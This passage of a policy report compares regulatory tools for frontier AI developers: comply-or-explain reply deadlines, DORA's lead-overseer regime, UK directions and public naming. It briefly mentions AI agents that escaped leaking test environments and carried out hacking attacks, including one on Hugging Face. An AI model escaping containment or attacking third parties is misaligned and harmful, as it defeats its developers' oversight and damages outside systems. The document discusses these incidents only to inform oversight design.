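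An agency can accept a recommendation and still not fully carry it out years later, as happened with the nuclear board's Recommendation 2020-1. In February 2020 the Board objected to changes that the Department of Energy wanted to make to its nuclear safety rule. The Department accepted part of the recommendation in June and published the new rule in October. The Board then revised its recommendation, and the Secretary accepted it in September 2021. In the acceptance letter, printed in the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021), the Secretary maintained that the existing rules already gave adequate protection. The Department promised to study whether to change the rule again but said it could not commit to an outcome. It also said that, on one point, accepting the recommendation did not mean agreeing that there was a safety concern. Nearly five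 years later, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that parts of the implementation plan were still outstanding.

The Department had a legal reason to be cautious, because American administrative law forbids an agency to decide a rulemaking's outcome in advance. A developer asked to change its own testing procedures would not have that excuse. If it answered "accepted, subject to further study", an authority could reasonably treat that as a refusal and still require reasons.

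### A refusal and its consequences

The same Board's Recommendation 2019-2 concerned the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the Department of Energy handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. In June 2019 the Board warned that a serious accident could expose a significant number of people to doses high enough to cause acute radiation sickness or death. It asked for immediate temporary protective measures, permanent controls later, and a review of whether the site could respond to such an accident and treat the victims.

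The Department asked for 45 more days on 31 July, according to the timeline in the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Safety of the Savannah River Tritium Facilities*, and rejected the whole recommendation on 10 September. The Department of Energy's *DOE Response to Recommendation 2019-2 of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2019) gives reasons for each part:

- On temporary measures, the Department said it had already reduced the amount of tritium in the buildings. Even if all of it escaped within 20 minutes, the calculated dose to the public would stay below the official guideline.
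- On permanent controls, it pointed to a new safety analysis that was nearly finished, 19 commitments to reduce the risk to nearby workers, and a planned replacement building designed to withstand earthquakes.
- On emergencies, it said that the tritium team ran about 50 drills a year and that a recent evaluation had found the site's programmes adequate. It did agree to assess whether local medical and emergency services were prepared.

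A formal response, the Department argued, would duplicate all this work and slow it down.

By the standards of company law, this was an excellent explanation, full of facts that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could check. But the Board was mainly worried about workers, and the Department's figure covered the public. The Board replied on 5 December that the Department's plans would not fully protect workers in the near or long term. It added that it had already considered these plans when it wrote the recommendation, which it reaffirmed unchanged.

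Under the statute, the Secretary then had 30 days to make a final decision. The Department refused again on 3 January 2020. This time it addressed the workers, arguing in a letter attached to the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision and Supporting Reasoning* that the high doses came from deliberately pessimistic calculations and were not what anyone should expect. It also complained that the Board had offered no new substantive information. The two sides therefore disagreed about how pessimistic a safety calculation should be, and neither could settle the question for the other. The Department had to report its decision to committees in both houses of Congress, but Congress could not make it accept the recommendation, as ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 03* points out. *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects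 Safety Board Recommendation* (2019), by the campaign group Savannah River Site Watch, described the initial refusal as the first in the Board's history.

The explanation was still useful because it contained promises. The Department had expected to approve the new safety analysis in 2019, and did so that December. In May 2020, Board staff found that the analysis dealt with some concerns the Board had raised in 2011 (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, *Staff Evaluation of NNSA's Proposed and Ongoing Actions for Improving Safety*, 2020). In October 2023 the Board asked for yearly reports on the remaining work, listing priorities, the resources assigned to them and a schedule. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2025), the part of the Department that runs the site, sent one in May 2025. The next was due on 4 April 2026 and did not arrive.

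By then the relationship between the Department and the Board was breaking down. The Department of Energy reported answering 21 of the Board's 25 requirements for reports in fiscal 2023. In its account of the first half of 2026, the Board listed eight explicit refusals of access to information and described its access problems as the worst in its history. The Spokesman-Review had also reported that the Board was about to shrink to one member and would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January 2026 unless the government appointed more. A duty to reply needs an authority with enough staff to ask and enough access to check the answers, and the government that creates the authority can take away both.

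### Reply periods and release cycles

These deadlines come from fields where recommendations concern things that stay in use for decades, such as a tritium building. An AI model may already have a successor when the reply arrives. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. If an evaluator had sent a recommendation about GPT-5.1 on the day of its release, a one-month deadline would have expired the day after GPT-5.2 came out. A 60-day deadline would have expired on 11 January and a 90-day deadline on 10 February.

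A simple formula gives the general case. Suppose a developer releases a model every T days, a recommendation arrives at a random point in that cycle, and the developer answers on the last permitted day, D. The chance that the next model comes out before the answer is

**P = D/T, up to a maximum of 1**

If a developer releases a model every 100 days, the next model comes out before the reply is due in 90% of cases under a 90-day deadline, 60% under a 60-day deadline and 30% under a 30-day deadline. If it releases a model every 60 days, the figures are 100% under a 90-day or 60-day deadline and 50% under a 30-day deadline.

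The harm from a slow reply depends on the recommendation. A recommendation to repair the filters on one model loses most of its value when the developer replaces that model, unless the successor has the same weakness. A recommendation to monitor all internal agents remains relevant when models are replaced, and a considered answer after 60 days could be more useful than a hasty one after ten. An authority can therefore avoid part of this harm by addressing its recommendations to a company's practices, rather than to individual models, wherever possible.

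A 30-day deadline does not help during an emergency. Only a week passed between OpenAI's outage of 4 July 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face. If a regulator had sent an urgent recommendation on the day of the outage, a 30-day deadline would have given OpenAI until 3 August to answer.

Incident-reporting laws use much shorter periods. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reporting an incident is easier than answering a recommendation, though, because the developer only has to describe what it knows, not decide what to change. These laws support requiring a very fast first message about what the developer is doing to contain the danger, but they don't show that it could properly assess a new safeguard in a day.

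### Urgent recommendations and extensions

The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the department's reply period from 90 to 30 days for recommendations that the NTSB defines as urgent. The authority that issues a recommendation thus decides how fast the recipient must reply. This is sensible when the authority has seen evidence of danger, but if it marked everything urgent, it would soon get replies that looked urgent but were no better than ordinary ones. A law could require the authority to state, for each urgent recommendation, what harm it expects to occur before the ordinary deadline.

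Some deadlines can be extended. The recipient of a coroner's report can apply to the coroner for more time, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) can give the Energy Secretary up to 45 extra days. The Board doesn't seem to have been strict about extensions. *DNFSB Gives Energy Dept. More Time to Reply to Recommendation* (Leone, 2020) reports that when the Department asked for the full 45 days to answer Recommendation 2020-1, the Board agreed the next day. For an AI developer, 45 days could be enough time to release the model in question, so an authority could reasonably ask for something in return for an extension, such as a temporary safeguard until the full answer arrives.

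### Whether the developer should wait

The nuclear statute does not stop the Department from going ahead while it and the Board disagree. The Department partially refused Recommendation 2020-1, then published the new safety rule before the Board had answered the refusal. When the Board revised its recommendation, it had to work with a rule that already existed.

Releasing a model before replying would matter even more with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer publishes for others to run. Once people have copied the parameters, the developer can't take them back, so agreeing to a safeguard 60 days later achieves little. Without a mandatory pause, a developer also loses nothing by delaying its reply, because it can release the model in the meantime.

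The objection is that a pause can destroy the developer's freedom to refuse and explain why. Suppose each day of delay costs a developer $1 million and the pause lasts until the regulator has judged the reply, which takes 30 days. Refusing then costs $30 million, however good the reasons are. The monitoring in the earlier example cost $4 million, so the developer would buy it even if it had a better and cheaper alternative. The recommendation would have the force of an order without the proof that an order normally requires. A pause that ended as soon as the developer sent its reasons would cost less, but it would reward developers for writing them quickly.

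A pause limited to releases would also not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test. The pause would have had to cover internal deployment and tests, which could also interrupt research on safeguards. The case for making the developer wait is strongest when the next step is irreversible or harm is already under way. In other cases, a temporary measure such as cutting the agents' internet access could reduce the risk while the developer works on its reply. The nuclear board took a similar approach at Savannah River, where it asked for temporary protection first and permanent controls later.

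### What short deadlines cost

A short deadline encourages developers to give the answer that takes the least work. To find out whether production safeguards would spoil a cybersecurity test, a developer might have to run the test with and without them and compare the results. If it has only a month to reply, it may skip the experiment and ask its lawyers for a letter that admits nothing. "We are already addressing this" is the safest sentence for such a letter, because the developer can use it without accepting the criticism or openly rejecting it. The Energy Department received extensions for both of the recommendations described above, which suggests that 45 days was too short for complicated technical questions, although the Department may also have asked for more time because it could get it.

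Writing replies also takes staff away from other work. Meta and its Oversight Board moved from quarterly to half-yearly progress reports so that the company's teams could use their limited resources to carry out recommendations first. A company has an obvious interest in reporting less often, but the Board agreed to the change. Standard forms can save some effort. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Response to a Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2022) gives recipients a template meant to keep their replies clear and focused on the coroner's concerns.

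The EU's air accident regulation lets an addressee report action that is still under consideration, along with the time that action needs. The addressee can therefore answer honestly before it has decided what to do. Under a similar rule for AI, a reluctant developer could keep a measure under consideration until the model was obsolete, unless the authority set a date for the next reply.

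## Supervision by a lead overseer

A regulator that cannot give orders to a company may be able to rely on other regulators that can give orders to the company's customers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) works this way for the technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. A lead overseer, the one authority that supervises a company on behalf of several regulators, inspects the company and recommends changes. If the company refuses, the lead overseer judges its reasons and publicly names the company if it finds them inadequate. National regulators can then order financial firms to stop using the company's service.

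The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, has applied since January 2025. Its recitals warn that a cyber incident at any of the EU's roughly 22,000 financial firms could spread quickly to the rest. Many of these firms rent computing from the same few companies, which do not need a licence from a financial regulator. A bank can negotiate with a large cloud provider, but it cannot see how the provider's failure would affect every other bank, and it may have no alternative.

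### How a provider becomes critical

Three EU agencies, together called the European Supervisory Authorities, decide which providers need direct oversight. They are the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). They designate a provider as critical after considering:

- how badly a large-scale failure would disrupt financial services;
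- how important the financial firms that rely on the provider are;
- how far those firms rely on it for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors;
- how hard it would be to replace.

All of these criteria measure dependence. A developer whose model could help attackers break into banks would not qualify if few banks used the model, but the provider of an irreplaceable payroll system might. The AI laws that use a compute threshold are based instead on what a model can probably do.

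Before designating a provider, the authorities send it the assessment and give it six weeks to respond. Oversight starts no later than a month after they notify the provider of the final decision. A company they have left out can apply for designation, and they must decide within six months.

A critical provider from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months, or EU financial firms are no longer allowed to use it. The rule is meant to put a company within reach of European courts, according to a recital to the European Union's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022). A law on frontier developers would need a similar rule in any country where they have customers but no offices.

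### One overseer, many examiners

The authorities choose the lead overseer according to which financial sector holds the most assets among the provider's customers. Suppose the banks that use a cloud provider hold €6 trillion in assets, the insurers and pension funds €3 trillion, and the investment firms and exchanges €1 trillion. The EBA, which is responsible for banking, then becomes the lead overseer. EIOPA would be the lead overseer for a provider with mostly insurance customers.

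A joint examination team helps the lead overseer supervise each critical provider. The team has staff from the three EU authorities and from the national regulators that supervise the provider's customers, and an official of the lead overseer coordinates it. Before using its main powers, the lead overseer must consult the Oversight Forum, a committee that includes the heads of the three authorities and a senior official from each member state. The providers pay fees that cover the full cost of oversight.

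The team can demand documents, question company representatives and enter business premises, but outside the EU it can inspect only if the provider consents and the foreign authority does not object. If an inspection abroad is impossible, the lead overseer has to work from the facts available to it, and it takes the gap into account in its recommendations. Early in DORA's first full year of oversight, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited even though the list included some EU subsidiaries. This limit would be serious for AI because much of what an examiner would want to see at OpenAI or Anthropic is in the United States.

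Recommendations can cover most of how a provider manages technology risk, including testing, governance, incident reporting, the physical security of data centres and how easily customers can move their data elsewhere. DORA specifically allows the lead overseer to recommend security measures, such as faster patches or better encryption, and changes to contract terms that could create a single point of failure. The overseer can also object to planned subcontracting. It may advise a provider to drop a subcontract only if the subcontractor is outside the EU, the work supports a critical or important function of a financial firm, and the arrangement poses a clear and serious risk.

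Several of these subjects would be relevant to a frontier developer. But the lead overseer assesses only the risk that a provider may pose to financial firms, and its inspections cover systems used for, or contributing to, the provider's services to those firms. Even if OpenAI were a critical provider, it could argue that a recommendation about its internal cyber tests fell outside DORA.

### From recommendation to suspension

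Suppose the EBA inspects a cloud provider and finds that it takes three weeks to install critical security patches. The EBA wants them installed within seven days. The dates below are invented, but the time limits are those in Articles 35, 40 and 42 of DORA.

| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The EBA completes its inspection | Three months to adopt recommendations |
| 8 March | The EBA tells the provider what it intends to recommend | 30 calendar days for comments |
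| 7 April | Last day for comments | |
| 3 May | The provider receives the recommendation | 60 calendar days to reply |
| 2 July | Last day to accept or give a reasoned explanation | |
| 19 July | The EBA publishes the provider's name after judging its explanation insufficient | None in the regulation |
| 1 September | A national regulator warns a bank that it has not dealt with the risk | The regulator may take a decision within 60 calendar days |
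| 31 October | The 60 days end | |

The provider can use the comment period in March only to submit evidence about the effect on customers outside finance and to suggest ways to reduce the risk. A hospital might run its records on the same servers as a bank, and a patch installed after too little testing could take both offline. The financial regulators have no responsibility for hospitals, so without this step they might never hear about the problem. A frontier developer's safeguards affect unrelated customers in the same way. A stricter filter on cybersecurity questions, for instance, could also block the security staff who defend a hospital's network.

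By 2 July the provider must either say it intends to follow the recommendation or explain why it will not. It might offer to isolate vulnerable servers within a day and keep its three weeks for testing patches. The EBA must then decide whether the explanation is sufficient. Article 42 contains no criteria for this, so the EBA could ask whether the alternative is as safe as the recommended measure, or only whether the provider has thought about it seriously.

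If the EBA finds the explanation insufficient, or receives no reply, it must publish the provider's name and the type and nature of the non-compliance. It does not publish them if doing so would cause disproportionate damage to the parties involved, or could seriously jeopardise financial markets or the stability of the financial system. These exceptions are most likely to protect the largest providers, because news of a serious weakness at a company that thousands of banks use could alarm investors. A notice about slow patching could also help attackers, but the EBA could leave out the technical details, since the notice should contain only what is relevant and proportionate for public awareness.

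Article 42 provides for publicly naming a provider that fails to reply to a recommendation or gives a poor explanation for refusing it, but not one that says it will comply and then does nothing. The EBA would find out, because it can demand a report on what the provider has done, and it must pass that report to the national regulators, but the public might not find out.

The national regulators receive the recommendation when the provider does, and they must inform the relevant financial firms of the risks. Those firms must take the risks into account when managing their suppliers. A bank might move its most sensitive data to another provider, or negotiate a contract that requires faster patches. If its regulator thinks the bank has not done enough, the regulator sends the warning shown in September. Article 42 does not require the regulator to wait for the public naming, so the warning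 could come sooner.

As a last resort, the regulator can order the bank to suspend all or part of its use of the service until the risks have been addressed or, where necessary, to end the contract. The regulator must consider how serious and long-lasting the non-compliance is, whether it was deliberate, and whether leaving the provider would endanger the bank's own operations. It must also give the bank enough time to adjust. A bank that runs its payments on one cloud may need far longer than 60 days to leave, so the threat is weakest against the providers that banks depend on most, even though that dependence is the reason for designating them.

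Even on this schedule, the warning period ends 181 days after the recommendation, long enough for a frontier developer to release several models.

### What the fines are for

DORA's financial penalty is easy to mistake for a fine for rejecting a recommendation. Under Article 35, the lead overseer imposes periodic penalty payments on a provider that does not comply with:

- a request for information under paragraph 1(a);
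- an investigation or inspection under paragraph 1(b);
- a request under paragraph 1(c) for a report on what it has done about earlier recommendations.

The penalty clause does not cover paragraph 1(d), which contains the power to issue recommendations. A provider that refuses a recommendation to install patches within seven days therefore cannot be fined for that refusal. If it also refuses to report what it has done about the recommendation, it can be fined, but only until it sends the report, even if it reports having done nothing.

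The penalty can be as high as 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance, for at most six months. It cannot begin until at least 30 days after the provider has been notified of what it must do. For a company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, average daily turnover is €100 million and the maximum penalty is €1 million a day. Over six months (about 182 days) this comes to about €182 million. For any provider, the maximum is

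**0.01 × T/365 × 182 ≈ 0.005T**

where T is its yearly turnover. A determined company could therefore withhold its records for half a year at a cost of about 0.5% of that turnover. In practice it would probably pay more than that in lost goodwill, since the lead overseer normally has to publish the penalty as well.

It makes sense to use the fines to enforce access. If a lead overseer cannot see a provider's patching records, neither it nor the national regulators that have to decide on a suspension can tell a good explanation from a poor one. The American nuclear safety board could have used a similar power when the Department of Energy refused it information. But even a well-informed lead overseer may be unable to stop a provider from carrying on as before. In the earlier inequality for the company's decision, the lead overseer can raise p, the chance that customers reject the explanation,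 but b, the chance of a suspension, depends on national regulators.

### Why the EU authorities cannot simply give orders

Part of the reason may lie in EU constitutional law. In 1958 the European Court of Justice ruled on a challenge by Meroni, an Italian steel company, to charges calculated by bodies to which the European Coal and Steel Community's executive had delegated powers. The Court held that an institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use a court could review, but not wide discretion, because that would transfer responsibility for policy choices to a body that the treaties had not entrusted with them. Lawyers call this the Meroni doctrine and apply it to EU agencies such as the EBA.

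DORA's penalty payments fit the doctrine well. The legislators defined the breach, capped the amount and limited the duration. A provider can also appeal a decision demanding information and challenge it before the Court of Justice. A general power to order changes to a cloud provider's security would be harder to defend. The EBA would have to weigh the stability of banks against the cost to the provider and the effect on hospitals, with few legal criteria for doing so. A recommendation avoids much of this difficulty because the provider can legally refuse it. The authorities that already supervise the financial firms then hold the power to suspend a service, which they exercise over those firms.

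But the doctrine only partly explains the design. In 2014 the Court upheld ESMA's power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in certain emergencies, finding that the legislation confined the power tightly enough. ESMA also supervises credit rating agencies directly and can fine them. The EU could therefore probably have given the lead overseers binding powers over narrowly defined matters, such as a maximum time for installing critical patches.

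A national parliament that sets up an AI regulator does not face this limit, so it should be careful about what it infers from DORA. DORA may omit direct orders only because it was awkward to give EU agencies the power to issue them, so the omission does not show that orders to technology companies fail.

### The first designations

The three authorities published their first list of critical providers on 18 November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they had started from registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, then assessed the providers with the national regulators and heard the companies' objections. The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 names, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the software companies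 SAP and Oracle, the data provider Bloomberg, and the telecoms groups Orange and Deutsche Telekom.

DORA requires the list to be updated every year, but in December 2026 Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* still referred to the 19 companies named the year before. None of them specialises in AI models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. An official at Ireland's central bank expected an AI company on the list "sooner rather than later".

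Google, which builds its own frontier models, is connected to the regime because Google Cloud is on the list. If banks buy those models through Google Cloud, the lead overseer could plausibly examine the service they receive. Google's internal research on unreleased models is much further from DORA's purpose.

There is little evidence yet on how companies respond. Neither Reuters' report nor the authorities' own account of their work in July 2026 mentions a recommendation to a provider or a public naming. The lead overseers may still have issued recommendations, because DORA requires publicity only when a provider fails to reply or gives a poor explanation, so there would be no public record of a provider that accepted every recommendation.

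Serious failures have continued. Reuters describes a Google Cloud outage that affected several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and a Microsoft outage in November that lasted 24 hours. These failures are weak evidence against oversight because it had existed for only about a year, but they show that designation alone does not make a service reliable.

*European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported in December that the authorities had been urged to act on big technology companies' poor patching. According to Reuters, Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested that regulators could eventually consider deadlines for security patches. The lead overseers can already recommend faster patches, since DORA names patches as a subject for recommendations. A compulsory deadline would go further, and it might suit patching better than comply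 or explain if few companies have a good reason for delay.

### The statement on frontier AI

On 31 July 2026, ten days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, the three authorities issued a joint statement on frontier models. The statement arose from a wider concern about models that can find and exploit serious weaknesses in computer systems very quickly. Earlier that month, the authorities had backed a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board about such models, according to ESMA's *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026).

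The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) encourages financial firms to improve how they prevent, detect and manage attacks that use AI. Its annex suggests automated patches for high-risk systems, continuous scans for weaknesses, fewer access permissions, and tests that simulate attacks with AI. It also asks firms to monitor the security of their whole supply chain, including software makers and open-source projects.

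The statement binds no one by itself. Its annex expressly adds no requirements, and the authorities ask firms to choose measures that suit their size and risks. EIOPA (2026) described the statement as a basis for discussions between firms and their regulators. But DORA still binds financial firms, and a bank that ignored the statement might find it harder to persuade its regulator that it had met its existing duties. A law firm's analysis published by Mondaq found no new legal obligations for the companies that supply frontier models, but predicted more detailed questions from their financial customers. Such questions would not necessarily change how a developer tests or releases a model.

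The authorities had also asked critical providers how they were dealing with the new risks. They used the answers to plan their oversight for 2027, when they expect inspections to cover providers' preparedness for AI-enabled attacks. So far, DORA treats frontier AI mainly as a threat that cloud companies and banks must defend against. The authorities would need a different law to make recommendations to the company that built the model used in an attack, or would at least need to designate that company as a supplier.

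### The British alternative

The United Kingdom chose a more direct method, in which regulators do not have to go through a provider's customers. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury designates critical third parties, and three regulators supervise them jointly: the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They can make and enforce rules, collect information and conduct investigations (HM Treasury, 2024). The Act also lets them direct a provider to do or refrain from doing something.

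The regime came into force on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury designated no companies for a year and a half, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*. Oversight of the cloud and technology businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle began on 13 July 2026. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November. Five of these nine groups also have a company on the EU's list. BlackRock's technology platform, Aladdin, may be missing from that list because DORA exempts financial firms that provide technology services to other financial firms.

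None of the nine specialises in frontier models. The British criteria, like the EU's, are based on dependence, and regulators supervise only the services that matter to the whole financial sector. The government expects the number of designations to remain small.

Designated companies must follow six fundamental rules similar to the high-level principles for British financial firms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*. These rules resemble the mandatory principles that Schuett and colleagues propose for frontier AI. In the patching example, a British regulator could first talk to the provider and, if still unconvinced, direct it to install patches within seven days. The provider would have to comply or challenge the direction, and no bank would need to move its data.

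The British regulators also take on more responsibility. If a seven-day limit caused outages in hospitals, the provider could say that it had followed the regulators' instructions. Under DORA, the provider would have had to decide whether the recommendation was safe to follow, and could legitimately have refused with a good explanation. Direct power over providers is most valuable when regulators know the right remedy and switching providers is difficult, which is probably often the case with patches. Regulators would have less reason to be confident about the remedy for an unfamiliar problem in an AI developer's test environment.

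The two systems can also overlap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the same legal entities on both lists, so a company could receive a recommendation from the EBA and a direction from the PRA about the same servers. If the direction came first, the company would usually have little reason to refuse the recommendation.

### One overseer or several

The EU's legislators chose a single lead overseer mainly to avoid duplication. They argued in the recitals that separate audits by many national regulators would burden providers and prevent any regulator from seeing the whole risk. DORA therefore allows national regulators to take measures concerning a provider only with the lead overseer's agreement once the overseer has adopted its yearly plan for that provider. Under Recital 93, printed with the European Union's *Article 42 Follow-up by competent authorities* (2022), they should rely on the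 lead overseer's assessment rather than monitor the provider individually.

This argument is stronger for frontier AI than for cloud computing. Few people outside the frontier developers know how to investigate a model's escape from a test environment. If five authorities each hired two such people, they might not be able to carry out a proper inspection. One authority with all ten could keep a permanent team at every company. It would also notice when two developers had the same weakness, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their leaking test environments in 2026.

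The disadvantage is that everyone inherits the lead overseer's mistakes. If each authority had a 30% chance of missing a serious weakness, two working independently would both miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But if each also had a 10% chance of making a harmful recommendation, the chance that at least one did so would rise to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Real authorities would gain less than this from a second examination because they would read many of the same company documents.

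A second examiner may catch a weakness that the first missed and that might otherwise never be noticed. It may also make a harmful recommendation, but under comply or explain the company can decline it by explaining why. The benefit of a second examiner is therefore larger relative to the harm than it would be if recommendations were binding, which is a reason to let outside evaluators or other regulators raise concerns, even if one authority coordinates them.

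Capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the industry it supervises, is a greater danger with a single overseer because a company that wants lenient treatment has only one authority to win over. The overseer's staff depend on the company to explain its technology and may hope to work there later. The AI companies are reportedly interested in joining DORA, perhaps because they want clear expectations and a single point of contact, and perhaps also because official oversight would help them sell to banks. Neither motive is improper, but an overseer should not take a company's enthusiasm as evidence that the oversight is demanding.

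DORA has some protection against a lead overseer being too lenient. National officials sit on the joint examination teams, and national regulators receive the recommendations and replies directly, so they would at least have the information to recognise a lenient judgement. Providers cannot withhold their fees to punish a critical report, so the fees give them little leverage. But the lead overseer alone decides whether an explanation is sufficient, so it can keep a poor one from being published without another authority's agreement.

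Conversely, the lead overseer may be firm while the national regulators do nothing. A regulator that orders its own banks to leave a large cloud provider makes them bear the cost first, while banks in other countries keep using the provider. Each regulator has a reason to wait for another to act. If the regulators' warnings do not produce a consistent response to a refusal that could affect much of the financial sector, the lead overseer may send them a non-binding, non-public opinion.

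## Public naming of developers that refuse

A lead overseer can publish a company's name even if the national regulators do nothing. Publication is tempting because it takes few resources and needs no one else's cooperation. But authorities name companies for four different reasons, and people who read only the headline can easily confuse these reasons.

An authority may name a developer for failing to reply by the deadline. The public learns that the company did not answer, but not whether its models are safe. Mistakes are mostly clerical, such as forgetting to log a reply.

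When an authority names a company for an insufficient explanation, as under DORA, the public learns that the company refused a specific measure and that the authority found its reasons inadequate. But the authority may be wrong. If a regulator had named OpenAI for refusing to keep production safeguards on during its cyber tests, it could have turned the public against a sound decision.

When an authority names a company for a proven breach, the public learns that the company broke a binding rule. The accusation is more reliable because the evidence has been tested, but it may come long after the danger has passed, and a court may still overturn the finding. A developer that refuses a recommendation and gives genuine reasons has normally not committed a breach.

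An authority can announce very early that a company is under investigation, but the public learns only that the authority has questions, and some of the companies will turn out to have done nothing wrong. In autumn 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) quotes him as committed to determining whether OpenAI should be held accountable. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that the subpoena did not mean investigators had found a violation.

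### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best causal evidence on naming comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces. Under a 2009 policy, it sent local media and trade publications a press release about any violation that led to a fine of at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

Johnson (2020) used this threshold as a natural experiment in *Regulation by Shaming*. A factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but under the policy only the first gets a press release. If other workplaces near the first factory then improve more than those near the second, publicity is the most likely reason.

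Johnson found that an OSHA press release about one facility led others to comply substantially better and have fewer injuries. JLC's *Study* reports that compliance at nearby facilities improved by 73%. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement without the press release. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved to avoid costly responses from their workers. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might therefore make press releases less effective.

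This is strong evidence that naming can deter others, but it may not carry over to frontier AI. The factories on both sides of the threshold received fines, so Johnson measured what publicity adds to inspections and penalties. Publicity might achieve less without a penalty. His main result is also about the effect on other facilities, whereas an authority that names a frontier developer mainly wants that developer to change its mind. Other developers would learn something only if they had the same weakness.

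The comparison with 210 inspections depends on one press release reaching many employers. An authority that supervises five developers can inspect all of them, so it has less need for a substitute for inspections. But the workers' reaction could be stronger in AI, because frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, who could leave a company that ignored a serious warning.

### The coroners' list

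On 1 January 2025, the Chief Coroner for England and Wales published the first list of bodies named solely for not answering a coroner's report, and called it a "badge of dishonour", according to *Dodging the ‘badge of dishonour’* (2025) by the law firm Ashfords. Ashfords counted 37 bodies on the list, 17 of them in healthcare.

Another law firm, Bevan Brittan, says the first list contained 46 unanswered reports. Mills & Reeve says coroners issued 713 reports in 2024, so about 6% lacked a reply. (Bevan Brittan gives 15%, but 46 is only about 7% of the 681 reports it counted.) In the later count that Clyde & Co cite, only 16 reports, or about 2%, still lacked a reply. If both counts were made in the same way, about 30 reports received replies after the list came out.

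That suggests an effect, but some of those replies would have come late anyway. The judiciary does not appear to have published a comparable rate for the years before the list, so it is unclear whether more recipients now meet the 56-day deadline. InquestIQ's *Badge of Dishonour* counts 63 missing replies from 47 organisations over three lists, but the length of later lists is also weak evidence because the judiciary removes an entry once the reply arrives.

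Removing an entry once the recipient replies gives recipients a reason to reply, but it also erases the record of late replies. A hospital that always replies two months late eventually looks the same as one that always replies on time. An AI regulator could keep the entry and add the date of the reply.

The list also gives recipients no reason to reply well, since no official grades the replies. The bodies that receive the most reports also have the most chances to appear on it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) includes a report sent to NHS England, which has received hundreds. A developer that let in many outside testers would likewise receive more recommendations than a secretive rival, and could be listed more often even if it answered a larger share of them. A regulator should therefore publish both the number of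 recommendations each developer received and the number it left unanswered.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's retreat

The FCA usually names a firm under investigation only in exceptional circumstances. In February 2024 it proposed to name firms whenever it judged that publication was in the public interest. Clifford Chance (2025) describes the aim as greater transparency and earlier education and deterrence. Other firms would learn what conduct worried the regulator before the case ended.

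The financial industry almost unanimously rejected the FCA's plan to name more firms under investigation, according to CMS's *Regulator retreat*. The FCA would have given a firm one business day's notice before naming it. Critics argued that early disclosure could unfairly damage the reputation of firms that had done nothing wrong, Accountancy Age's *FCA abandons plan to ‘name and shame’ more firms under investigation* (2025) reports. The FCA then offered ten days' notice and added the effect on the firm to its public interest test. The industry was still not satisfied, and the FCA dropped the plan on 12 March 2025. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said the regulator had always aimed for a broad consensus (Nazir, *FCA drops plan to name and shame firms under investigation*).

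Both sides had a good argument. Suppose a regulator opens 20 investigations and 8 end without a finding of misconduct. Naming all 20 firms at the start warns customers early about 12 of them but harms 8 that did nothing wrong. Waiting spares the 8, but customers may go on dealing with the other 12 for years. Extending the notice to ten days does little for the 8, because they can't prove their innocence in that time. The FCA withdrew the plan before trying it, so the episode shows how much opposition such naming can provoke, but not whether it would have worked.

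The FCA did go ahead with a narrower proposal, which lets it confirm an investigation that the firm or a partner regulator has already announced (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). This would suit AI incidents, which often become public before any regulator acts. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack almost two months before Bonta announced his investigation in September 2026, so the announcement added little to the damage.

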